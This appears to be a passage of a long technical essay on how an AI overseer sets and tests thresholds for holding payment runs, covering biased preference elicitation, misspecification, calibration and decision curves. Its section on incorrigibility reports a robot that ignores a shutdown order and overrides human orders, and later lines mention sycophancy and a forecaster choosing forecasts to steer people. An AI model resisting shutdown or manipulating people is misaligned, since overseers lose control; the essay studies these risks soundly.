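Choosing a more cautious rule would not have helped. The largest regret is a maximum over the hypotheses in the set, which excludes B = 9. An averaging overseer gives B = 9 a weight of zero, which stays zero whatever the evidence. The contamination class only redistributes 5% of the belief within the recorded range.

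Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, make the same point about beliefs. They call a person who takes the worst case over a fixed set of models "misspecification neutral", because that person behaves as if the set contained the truth. Their alternative surrounds the set with a "protective belt" of other models, which count for less the further they are from it. In the simplest version, with a single starting belief q, the value of an action is

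min over r of [E_r(u) + λR(r‖q)].

Here r is any other belief, E_r(u) is the action's expected utility under r, and R is relative entropy, which measures how far r is from q. A lower λ represents more concern that q is wrong.

Suppose the overseer puts 95% on B = 1.43, the middle of the biased answers, and 5% on B = 9. Plain averaging leads to a release at p = 0.20. If we score a clean run sent on time as zero, the belt leads to a hold once λ is below about 0.37. But if q gives B = 9 no weight, no value of λ leads to a hold, because relative entropy is infinite for any belief that gives weight to a value q rules out. This kind of belt therefore protects an overseer who gave the true value too little weight, but not one who left it out entirely.

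Watson and Holmes stress that how much a wrong model matters depends on the decision. They give the example of a statistician who fits a bell curve to data from a very different distribution. With a large sample, this may hardly affect an estimate of the mean, but it can badly distort the estimated probability that a value falls in a certain interval. The shared bias is harmless at p = 0.05 or p = 0.60, where the right action is the same for B = 1.43 and B = 9, but between 0.10 and 0.41 it leads to the wrong action every time. Across all forecasts, cautious stakeholders lose an average of 0.49 per run, far more than anyone loses from the spurious answer. At the original threshold of 0.167, they lose an average of 0.02.

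### More answers to the same questionnaire

If the answers share a bias, collecting more of them only makes the overseer more confident. Suppose the mean of B is really 6, but a badly worded question halves every answer, and the answers have a standard deviation of 3. With 9 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 1 to 5. At p = 0.20 the decision depends on whether the mean of B is above 4, which is inside the interval, so the overseer can see that the right decision is still uncertain. With 900 answers the interval is 2.8 to 3.2, so the overseer confidently releases the run, and the stakeholders lose 0.4 on average.

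*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) gives a real example of this effect, though the bias came from who answered and not from the wording. It compares two very large American surveys with official figures. In March 2021, one overestimated vaccination rates in the states by 16 percentage points and the other by 9. According to the paper, larger samples make people more confident in such wrong estimates.

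Bayesian methods have the same weakness. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves new results about where beliefs settle as data accumulate when the model is wrong. The beliefs gather around the best approximation the model contains, which may be far from the truth. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) reports that the ranges such a model produces can also be badly overconfident. A range meant to contain the right value 95% of the time may contain it at a rate arbitrarily far from that.

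People can share a bias just because they answer under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines people who rate answers for language model developers. Some of these raters may be distressed by their work. The paper argues that if working conditions push many raters in the same direction, averaging their ratings may not remove the bias, which can then influence the trained model. Its parameter values are illustrative, so it shows how this could happen but does not estimate the size of the effect.

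### Answers that rule out almost nothing

When the answers are vague, the undecided band runs from 0.05 to 0.95. If forecasts are spread evenly, an overseer who refers undecided cases to the stakeholders will refer nine runs in ten. An overseer who follows a default will effectively use a threshold of either 0.05 or 0.95, so the stakeholders' answers will rarely affect the decision.

Averaging and minimax regret still produce a definite threshold of 0.095, but that number comes mostly from the overseer's choices. If the overseer treats every threshold in the range as equally likely, instead of using the two ends, averaging gives 0.31. If the overseer uses B + H as the unit instead of H, averaging the two ends gives 0.50.

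The contamination class is the most misleading here. Its range of 0.091 to 0.099 looks precise, but the 5% represents doubt about a main belief that the overseer invented. Limiting the worst case to values near a central estimate, as Zhang and colleagues do, has a similar drawback, because with these answers the centre is a B of about 9.5, which no stakeholder gave. The band at least fairly represents how little the overseer knows.

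### Wrong models of how choices reveal values

An overseer can also infer preferences from what people do, but this requires a model of how their choices relate to their values. If the model is wrong, the inferences can be wrong even when the record of choices is perfect. Researchers raised this problem for the off-switch game soon after its publication, because its main theorem assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the machine considers.

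*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. If its model is correct, it does at least as well by acting on its best estimate as by always obeying, and better if the person sometimes gives poor orders.

In the simulations, a person's preferences were weights on ten features of each action. A robot whose model lacked some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience, but still learned to do better than one that always obeyed. Suppose the overseer's model in the payment run includes only fraud and delay, and the suppliers order a release one Thursday because they must pay wages on Friday. The model has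 no feature for wages, so the overseer will take the order for a mistake and overrule it.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test of the robot's model. A robot that chooses the preferences that best fit the orders, without any prior belief, should agree with nearly every order when it considers that order alone. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period, such as ten orders, and checks how often it agrees. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should continue to obey. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse.

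*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a machine could pass the test and still be dangerous. Suppose it cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It will predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial, then choose the bad action every time.

Carey's main example is a robot with a possible programming error. The robot can take a safe path, worth 1 to the person, or a risky path, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a reversed sign makes the robot value the bad outcome at 54. A robot with this error takes the risky path whatever the person says and ignores an order to shut down along the way. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the expected value by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2, so the expected value is negative.

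More evidence does not help, because the robot becomes surer which case it is in but still misjudges what that case is worth. If the programmers instead force the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe path and then a shutdown. That plan is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.9. Even a forced shutdown fails if the robot can find a route around the point where the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid. For payments, the equivalent would be a supplier's right to demand a hold, whatever the overseer believes about B and H.

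Small modelling errors can matter too. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of the standard models for inferring goals from behaviour is robust to even a slight mistake about how much people discount the future or how actions lead to outcomes. This holds with unlimited data. Many sets of values produce identical behaviour at one discount rate but not at another, so a learner that assumes the wrong rate may infer values almost unrelated to the true ones. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often such large errors occur.

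### Strength of preference and mixed groups

Choices can also fail to show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who are still finding out what they like. If all we know is that their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, we can learn which action they favour but not by how much. Similarly, an overseer who only sees a supplier choose at p = 0.20 learns whether B is above 4, but not whether it is 5 or 50. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the strength of people's preferences can be recovered, up to a constant, if they keep making mistakes that become rarer as more is at stake.

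Pooling different people's choices makes it harder to tell how strong their preferences are. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict their choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many noisy comparisons by one person would reveal the strength of that person's preferences. In practice the comparisons come from many people, so a 60–40 split could reflect mild preferences or two groups with strong, opposing ones.

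*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer an option by 1 unit and 30% dislike it by M units. If M is 3 or more, the option is bad on average, yet the standard method chooses it however large M is. Someone who would lose 99 units and someone who would lose 5 both reject the option almost every time. Because their choices look alike, the method in effect gives less weight to people with strong preferences.

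Their fix depends only on which option wins most comparisons. In simulations with "digital twins" of real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The supporting proof assumes that preferences are symmetric around their average, which they are not in the 70–30 example. When M is 3 in that example, about 53% of choices favour the bad option, so the fix would choose it too.

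Other recent work concerns biased answers. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, is a rational response to biased feedback when the model's picture of human preferences is too simple. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises the common assumption that all answers are equally reliable. Its method uses a language model to find comparisons where psychologists would expect a bias, then gives the answers to those comparisons less influence. This improved learning even when the detection was imperfect.

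That result is compatible with an earlier proof by Milli and colleagues that a robot using the best-fitting preferences acts the same even if it misjudges how reliable the person is. A uniform mistake about reliability only rescales the estimated preferences, whereas treating unequally reliable answers as equal changes which answers count most. The paper on cognitive bias acknowledges a risk of paternalism, since a machine decides which of people's stated preferences to discount.

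### Remedies and what they cost

Eliciting preferences by two different methods helps against a bias that affects only one of them. Suppose the questionnaire puts B between 1 and 1.86, but the stakeholders' past decisions suggest 6. The overseer's set should then span at least 1 to 6, which gives an undecided band from 0.14 to 0.50. The run at p = 0.20 now falls in that band, so the overseer has a reason to ask further questions. An overseer who uses minimax regret would still release the run, but would report a possible regret of 0.4 instead of zero.

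The gap between the two estimates is only a minimum because the truth, here B = 9, can lie outside both. Comparing the methods requires a second round of elicitation and makes the band more than twice as wide, which leads to more referrals. If both methods share a bias, the gap will be small and the overseer will be more confident than before. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether a person's bias can be identified from behaviour at all, and argues for active intervention over passive observation. For an overseer, that could mean rewording the same choice and checking whether stakeholders' answers change.

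Checking for contradictions takes less effort. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using how often raters contradict themselves as a sign of whether their answers express real preferences. This can expose careless or improvised answers, but it would miss the shared bias, because stakeholders who all trust the same non-existent insurance can still answer consistently.

Contamination works well against a few bad answers, but how well it works against a shared bias depends on which values of B the overseer allows. With the biased average of 1.43 and B allowed to be as high as 9, contamination must reach 34% before the release at p = 0.20 stops being robust. If B can be as high as 99, 2.6% is enough. With 5% contamination and this wider range, the thresholds in the class range from 0.137 to 0.415, so the overseer would be unsure about many more runs.

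*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020), a retitled version of the Los Angeles housing study, allows for error in each answer but limits how large the errors can be. In a simple version for the payment run, a stakeholder who says "release" at 20% might really gain up to e from a hold. B can then be as high as 4 + 5e, and the largest regret from releasing is e. The reported guarantee therefore holds only if the overseer's guess for e is large enough. If the true B is 9, any e below 1.0 would understate the regret.

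Trimming removes the most extreme answers before averaging. Suppose there are 40 answers: 19 give B as 1, 19 give it as 9, and two spurious ones give it as 99. Dropping the two highest and the two lowest brings the threshold based on the average B back up from 0.093 to 0.161. The median is usually even safer, but here the two spurious answers break an even split between 1 and 9, so the median B is 9 and the threshold is 0.10.

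Trimming is harmful if the extreme answers are true. If a fraud would ruin two suppliers, each would gain 11.0 from a hold at p = 0.12, but an overseer who trims their answers would release the run. Trimming also makes a shared bias worse if a few stakeholders know that the insurance doesn't exist, because it removes their answers. When only a few answers are extreme, calling the people who gave them is better than trimming.

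Asking about consequences instead of thresholds addresses the cause of some biases. The overseer could ask suppliers what they would do if a payment came a day late, how much of a stolen payment they would get back, and whether they could still pay their staff. These questions are easier to answer than "what chance of fraud would justify a hold?", so the answers should also be less vague. The overseer can check some of them. In the example, reading the insurance policy would expose the shared bias.

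The disadvantage is that the overseer must turn the consequences into values for B and H. Two suppliers who face the same loss may mind it to different degrees, and an overseer who fills in that difference uses their own values in place of the suppliers'. The overseer can limit this by telling stakeholders the facts first, then asking them to choose between holding and releasing at several stated chances of fraud. That takes longer, and the way the overseer presents the facts can bias every stakeholder in the same way.

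## Testing a threshold in use

An overseer using a threshold of 0.10 may still hold too few runs, either because the forecasts are too low or because the stakeholders never wanted 0.10. The overseer can check the forecasts against records of past fraud, but has to ask the stakeholders whether the threshold is what they want.

A constant bias in p shifts the effective threshold, so the overseer should check for bias in past runs with forecasts close to the cut-off. If the threshold is meant to be 0.10, about a tenth of these runs should have contained fraud. If a fifth did, the overseer has in effect been using a threshold of 0.20.

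When few runs fall near the cut-off, the overseer can compare larger groups. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a forecast does better than never intervening if the rate of harm among flagged cases is above t, and better than always intervening if the rate among unflagged cases is below t. This test is fairly weak. An overseer who held only runs with forecasts above 0.30 could pass it at t = 0.10 if 9% of the released runs contained fraud, even though many of those runs should have been held.

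Both checks require the overseer to find out whether harm was coming. Holding the payments for a day gives the overseer time to examine them, but a doctor who prescribes a preventive drug may never learn whether the patient would have fallen ill without it.

### The thresholds language models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of language models that can either act on their own prediction or escalate the decision to a person. Escalating has a labour cost c_l, and acting on a wrong prediction has a larger cost c_w. A model should escalate when its probability of being correct is below

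τ = 1 − c_l/c_w.

This is the usual intervention threshold, stated for success instead of harm. Escalation is the intervention, and p is the probability that the prediction is wrong. Escalating a wrong prediction avoids a net loss of c_w − c_l, which is B, and escalating a correct one adds a loss of c_l, which is H. So t = c_l/c_w, or 1 − τ. Under the cautious hypothesis, the loss is 1 for a delay and 10 for a released fraud, so τ is 0.90 and t is 0.10.

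The researchers tested eight models from four families, mainly on four sets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether readers would call Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each prompt included information about how accurate such predictions were, such as the fact that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

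In the basic version, nobody told the models how bad an error was compared with an escalation, so their choices reflected their own default thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and defined its threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, while the smaller GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, behaved as if an error were 11 times as bad. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold.

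A threshold above 100% implies that a model would escalate most decisions even if it were always right, which no ratio of costs could justify. But such a threshold comes from extending a fitted line, and several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so the thresholds only roughly summarize how the models behave.

To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, the researchers withheld the stated accuracy. If a model then escalated as often as it had at a stated accuracy of 90%, they inferred that its own estimate was 90%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. Its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. An overseer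 should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of case.

The inference assumes that a model keeps the same threshold with and without the signal. A model that became more hesitant for some other reason when the signal was missing would look underconfident.

### Teaching a model the right threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes τ 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the best policy:

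| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, stating the costs has no effect by itself, but doing so improved GPT-5-mini's performance by 11 points. Both models did best when they were given the costs and had room to reason about them. Even then, one model chose wrongly in about one case in five and the other in about one in eight.

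Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost no errors across six cost ratios, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

When the researchers removed the signal, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At very high or low cost ratios, any figure in that range leads to the same decision, so the decision was often still correct. But at a ratio of four, only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct. The training had taught the model to apply a threshold, but not to estimate its own accuracy. The experiment also took the cost ratio as given, so it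 could not show whether the people affected would have chosen four.

### Forecasts for tasks with many steps

When an AI agent completes a task in several steps, a calibrated probability for each step does not guarantee a calibrated probability for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero.

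Suppose an agent prepares the payment run in ten steps, each with a 2% chance of an error that would cause a loss. The chance of at least one error is about 18% if the errors are independent, but 2% if they always occur together. With a threshold of 0.10, the overseer should hold the run in the first case and release it in the second, although the forecast for each step is correct in both.

Lin and colleagues tested agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. In long simulated household tasks, errors tended to cluster, so multiplying the steps' success rates made the agents look less reliable than they were. On short chains of questions, the agents were overconfident at each step, and multiplying their stated confidence made them look too reliable. Their stated confidence also did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used the step number.

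To fix this, the overseer can test forecasts for the whole task directly. At set points during each task, the overseer records the forecast probability that the task will succeed. Later, the overseer groups similar forecasts and compares them with the share of tasks in each group that succeeded. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the results separately for early and late steps. In their data, combining all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

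### When equal risks call for different actions

Even a perfect forecast of harm may not show where intervention would help. Lin and colleagues compare an agent that might open the wrong file with one that might email the wrong person. The two errors could be equally likely, but the file is easy to close and the email may be impossible to take back.

The threshold formula can account for this if B and H are specific to the case. Suppose the bank can recall some payments, so that a released fraud costs cautious stakeholders 4 instead of 10. B is then 3 and the threshold for those payments is 0.25. At p = 0.20, the overseer should release the payments the bank can recall and hold the rest.

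B can also be zero because it is too late to help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed AI agents' attempts at simulated household tasks. From the same point in each attempt, they tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing the task over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Raising or lowering the threshold could not separate the two groups, because they were mixed together at every level of risk.

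Better calibration did not help either. Rescaling the agents' confidence scores cut their calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average shortfall from the best action stayed at 0.318. When the researchers trained a predictor on the results of intervening rather than on whether the agent would fail, the shortfall fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on those results handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. A controller that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only intervention was having the model check its own answer.

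Interventions can also cause more harm than a short delay. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that interrupting agents that usually succeed made them perform worse, sometimes drastically. Interrupting agents that usually fail raised their success rate by only about one to three percentage points. A pilot that measured how often interruptions rescued or disrupted a task correctly predicted which agents would benefit. An overseer could run a similar pilot to check the factual part of B and H before asking anyone about values.

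### Cut-offs based on percentiles

Some systems set the cut-off at a percentile of a risk score. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) study a cheap AI agent that hands difficult computer tasks to a more expensive one. They set the cut-off so that the cheap agent hands over a chosen share of tasks. After a handover, the cheap agent monitors the expensive one and prompts it to reconsider when the risk score is above the 90th percentile of past scores.

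Intervening on a fixed share of cases controls spending, but the resulting cut-off doesn't represent anyone's view of how bad an error is. Suppose the overseer always holds the riskiest tenth of payment runs. In a quiet month, that might mean holding every run with a forecast above 0.04, which implies that a missed fraud is 24 times as bad as a needless hold. In a month with many frauds, the cut-off might be 0.45 and the ratio about 1.2, even though the stakeholders' values hadn't changed.

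A percentile is reasonable when the overseer's staff can examine only a tenth of the runs. But the stakeholders' threshold should still apply within that limit, so that the staff don't hold runs with a 4% chance of fraud just to fill their quota.

### Comparing policies across many thresholds

The overseer can compare policies before stakeholders have agreed on a threshold. Decision curve analysis does this by calculating each policy's net benefit at every threshold in a plausible range. The formula is

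net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of cases, TP is the number of interventions when harm was coming, and FP is the number of needless interventions. The factor t/(1 − t) equals H/B, so the result is in units of B. An analysis based on expected regret gives the same ranking.

Suppose the overseer has records of 1,000 runs. Fraud occurred in 30 of the 600 runs with a forecast of 0.05, 90 of the 300 with a forecast of 0.30, and 80 of the 100 with a forecast of 0.80. If stakeholders' threshold is 0.10, holding the runs in the upper two groups stops 170 frauds and delays 230 clean runs. The net benefit is 0.170 − 0.230/9 = 0.144, equivalent to stopping 144 frauds per 1,000 runs without delaying any clean runs.

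| Policy | t = 0.10 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every run | 0.111 | −0.067 | −0.600 |
| Hold forecasts of 0.30 and 0.80 | 0.144 | 0.093 | −0.060 |
| Hold forecasts of 0.80 only | 0.078 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Release every run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Holding every run is never the best policy in this range, so the overseer can rule it out without knowing more about preferences. The middle two policies differ only in how they treat runs with a forecast of 0.30, so the choice between them depends only on whether the threshold is above or below that value. The analysis therefore leaves stakeholders with a narrower question to answer.

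Some researchers prefer a single score for each forecast. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging only over thresholds that matter for the decision, such as 5% to 20%, rather than all those from 0% to 100%. This is an improvement, but any such average still weights some thresholds more than others.

### Uncertainty about the net benefit

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model for deciding which men should have a prostate biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing 9 men in 100 a biopsy without missing any more cancers.

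With 600 patients, this difference falls just short of statistical significance. Vickers and colleagues would use the model anyway, because doctors have to choose some policy and should choose the one with the highest expected net benefit. They compare this to choosing between two buses to the station. If one is on time 70% of the time and the other 67%, it makes sense to take the first, even if the difference could be due to chance. Demanding statistical significance would also make much research impossible. At an intervention threshold of 5%, even a study of 250,000 patients would probably fail to show that the model was better.

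A Bayesian version replaces significance tests with the probability that one policy is better than another. In the payment records, 90 of the 300 runs with a forecast of 0.30 contained fraud. If the overseer initially treats all fraud rates as equally likely, there is about a 98% chance that the true rate is above 0.25, so stakeholders with that threshold should want these runs held. With only 30 such runs, 9 of them containing fraud, the chance would be 77%. Holding would still be the better choice, but there would be more reason to collect further data.

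Cruz and Korthauer (2024), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca*, apply this approach to a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer, using data on 2,403 patients. At a threshold of 6%, the model is almost certainly better than treating everyone or no one. At 41%, there is only a 74% chance that it is better than a hypothetical existing test, so someone who wants to avoid abandoning an established practice by mistake might wait for more evidence. But 41% is simply the share of patients in the data who had cancer, so that comparison is relevant only if some patients or doctors would want such a high threshold.

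They also calculate that better data could be worth at most 3 additional cancers found per 1,000 decisions. The calculation is the same as the one for the value of asking stakeholders, except that the uncertainty is about how well each policy performs.

### Groups with the same threshold but different stakes

Net benefit is measured in units of B, so combining groups assumes that B is equally large for all of them. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can reverse a conclusion even when everyone has the same threshold.

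In one example, two equally large groups have a threshold of 6.25%. Detecting and treating a disease improves quality of life by 60 points in one group and 45 in the other. A diagnostic model finds 90% of cases in the first group and 98% in the second. Its combined net benefit is 0.4693, compared with 0.4667 for treating everyone. But average quality of life is lower with the model, at 91.49 instead of 91.50, because most of the missed cases are in the group that would gain more from treatment.

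Wang and colleagues recommend analysing each group separately. If the same policy is better in every group, differences in B cannot change the overall ranking. Otherwise, the overseer can calculate how different the groups' values of B must be to reverse the ranking. To illustrate the problem, the researchers chose a threshold of 3% for a model that predicts heart disease. Using the model was better for women, while treating everyone was better for men. The overall preference for the model would reverse if treatment helped men more than 2.16 times as much as women. Existing trials suggest a ratio of about 1.87.

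### Calibration for particular decisions

A forecast can support a particular set of decisions without being accurate in every respect. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) restates a definition of decision calibration from Zhao and colleagues. That definition requires the losses a decision-maker expects from the forecast to match the actual losses on average, for a given set of loss functions and decision rules. The paper extends the idea to losses that are nonlinear in the outcome.

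In the payment run, the overseer needs the forecasts to be right on average in only three groups: below 0.10, between 0.10 and 0.50, and above 0.50. The expected losses will then be correct under both the cautious and even hypotheses. This is much easier to test than full calibration, which requires the same at every forecast value. According to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025), full calibration implies decision calibration.

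*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes the two benefits of a fully calibrated forecast as "no surprises" and "no regrets". Decision-makers' average loss matches what they expected, and they could not have done better by turning the forecasts into actions differently. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures miscalibration by the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the forecasts. If this maximum is 0.01, cautious stakeholders, whose utilities span 10 units, could lose up to 0.10 units per run.

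Being able to estimate such a measure from limited data also matters. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) presents measures that limit the harm to any decision-maker and can be estimated from a small sample nearly as precisely as possible.

None of this makes a forecast informative. An overseer who gives every run a 0.20 chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated if a fifth of runs contain fraud, but that forecast doesn't help anyone decide which runs to hold. Several different forecasts can also be decision calibrated, so a forecaster with its own aims can choose the one that leads other people to act as it wants (*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, 2025).

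### Limits on average harm

Conformal risk control starts from a limit on average harm, α, and finds a cut-off that meets it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) sets out the standard method. If the losses in n past cases are between 0 and 1, the overseer uses the highest cut-off for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is the loss that case i would have caused at that cut-off. The added 1 allows for the next case being as bad as possible. The expected loss in the next case is then at most α, provided that it comes from the same process as the past cases.

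Suppose the loss is 1 when the overseer releases a fraud and 0 otherwise. In the records of 1,000 runs, a limit of 5% allows up to 49 released frauds, so the overseer can release the 600 safest runs and must hold the rest. A limit of 13% allows up to 129, so the overseer can also release runs with a forecast of 0.30. The first policy suits stakeholders with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.30, and the second suits those with higher thresholds. Choosing the limit α therefore also sets a threshold, but without considering needless holds. If fraud became rarer, the same limit could allow the overseer to release riskier runs, even though nobody's values had changed.

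The guarantee also holds only on average. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), other methods can keep the loss below the limit with high probability, but they tend to be more conservative.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) shows that the method's standard proof requires the loss to move in only one direction as the cut-off changes. The number of released frauds meets this condition, but the stakeholders' total loss does not, because a lower cut-off both prevents frauds and causes more delays. All three of these 2026 papers extend the method to such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, for instance, gives a guarantee that depends on how much the result can change when one past case is removed. These extensions could limit the stakeholders' total loss, but the overseer would still have to supply B and H to calculate it.

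### Predicting what stakeholders will endorse

The overseer can test beliefs about preferences in much the same way as forecasts of fraud. Before each decision, the overseer predicts what share of stakeholders would endorse a hold, and later asks a sample of them to review the case. If the predictions are calibrated, about 60% of reviewers should endorse the holds for which the overseer predicted 60%.

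The prediction follows from the overseer's beliefs about thresholds. For example, suppose the overseer thinks five stakeholders have thresholds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. At p = 0.25, three of the five should endorse a hold. If nearly all five do, the overseer has probably overestimated some of the thresholds.

Such tests appear to be uncommon. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on AI systems that adapt to the people they work with. Only 10 modelled any uncertainty about those people, mostly using broad traits, self-reports or reliance on the system.

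The sample should include released runs as well as held ones. An overseer who asks only about held runs will learn which holds stakeholders thought were needless, but not which released runs they wanted held. The sample also needs to be large enough. With 100 independent verdicts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% support from 45% but not from 55%. Repeated verdicts from the same few people provide less information.

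Hindsight bias is a serious problem for these reviews. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff found that people thought the outcome of a historical event had been more predictable if they knew what it was. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported a related effect in 1988. People judged the same medical decision more harshly when the patient died than when the patient recovered, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both cases.

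Suppose 60% of stakeholders would endorse a hold at p = 0.25 if they knew only what the overseer knew. After learning the result, 90% endorse it if there was fraud, but only 30% do if the run was clean. Three quarters of the runs are clean, so average support is 45%, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that most stakeholders wanted a higher threshold. When a released run turns out to be fraudulent, the bias favors a lower threshold, since reviewers may feel that the overseer should have seen the fraud coming.

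The best protection is to ask reviewers for their verdicts before anyone knows the outcome. A day's hold often leaves time for this. When that is impossible, the overseer can show reviewers the original forecast and evidence without the result, or give them cases from another company. The overseer can also tell a random half of the reviewers what happened. Any systematic difference between the two halves' verdicts then measures the effect of knowing the outcome.

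Reviewers need to see the forecast, as they do for any question about a hold. The overseer should present it neutrally, because a persuasive explanation could raise support without showing that the threshold was right.

The overseer can use verdicts to test a median threshold directly but not an averaged one, because verdicts don't show how much each person has at stake. To test an averaged threshold, the overseer could ask reviewers who disagree with a decision how many days' delay they would have accepted to have it go the other way.
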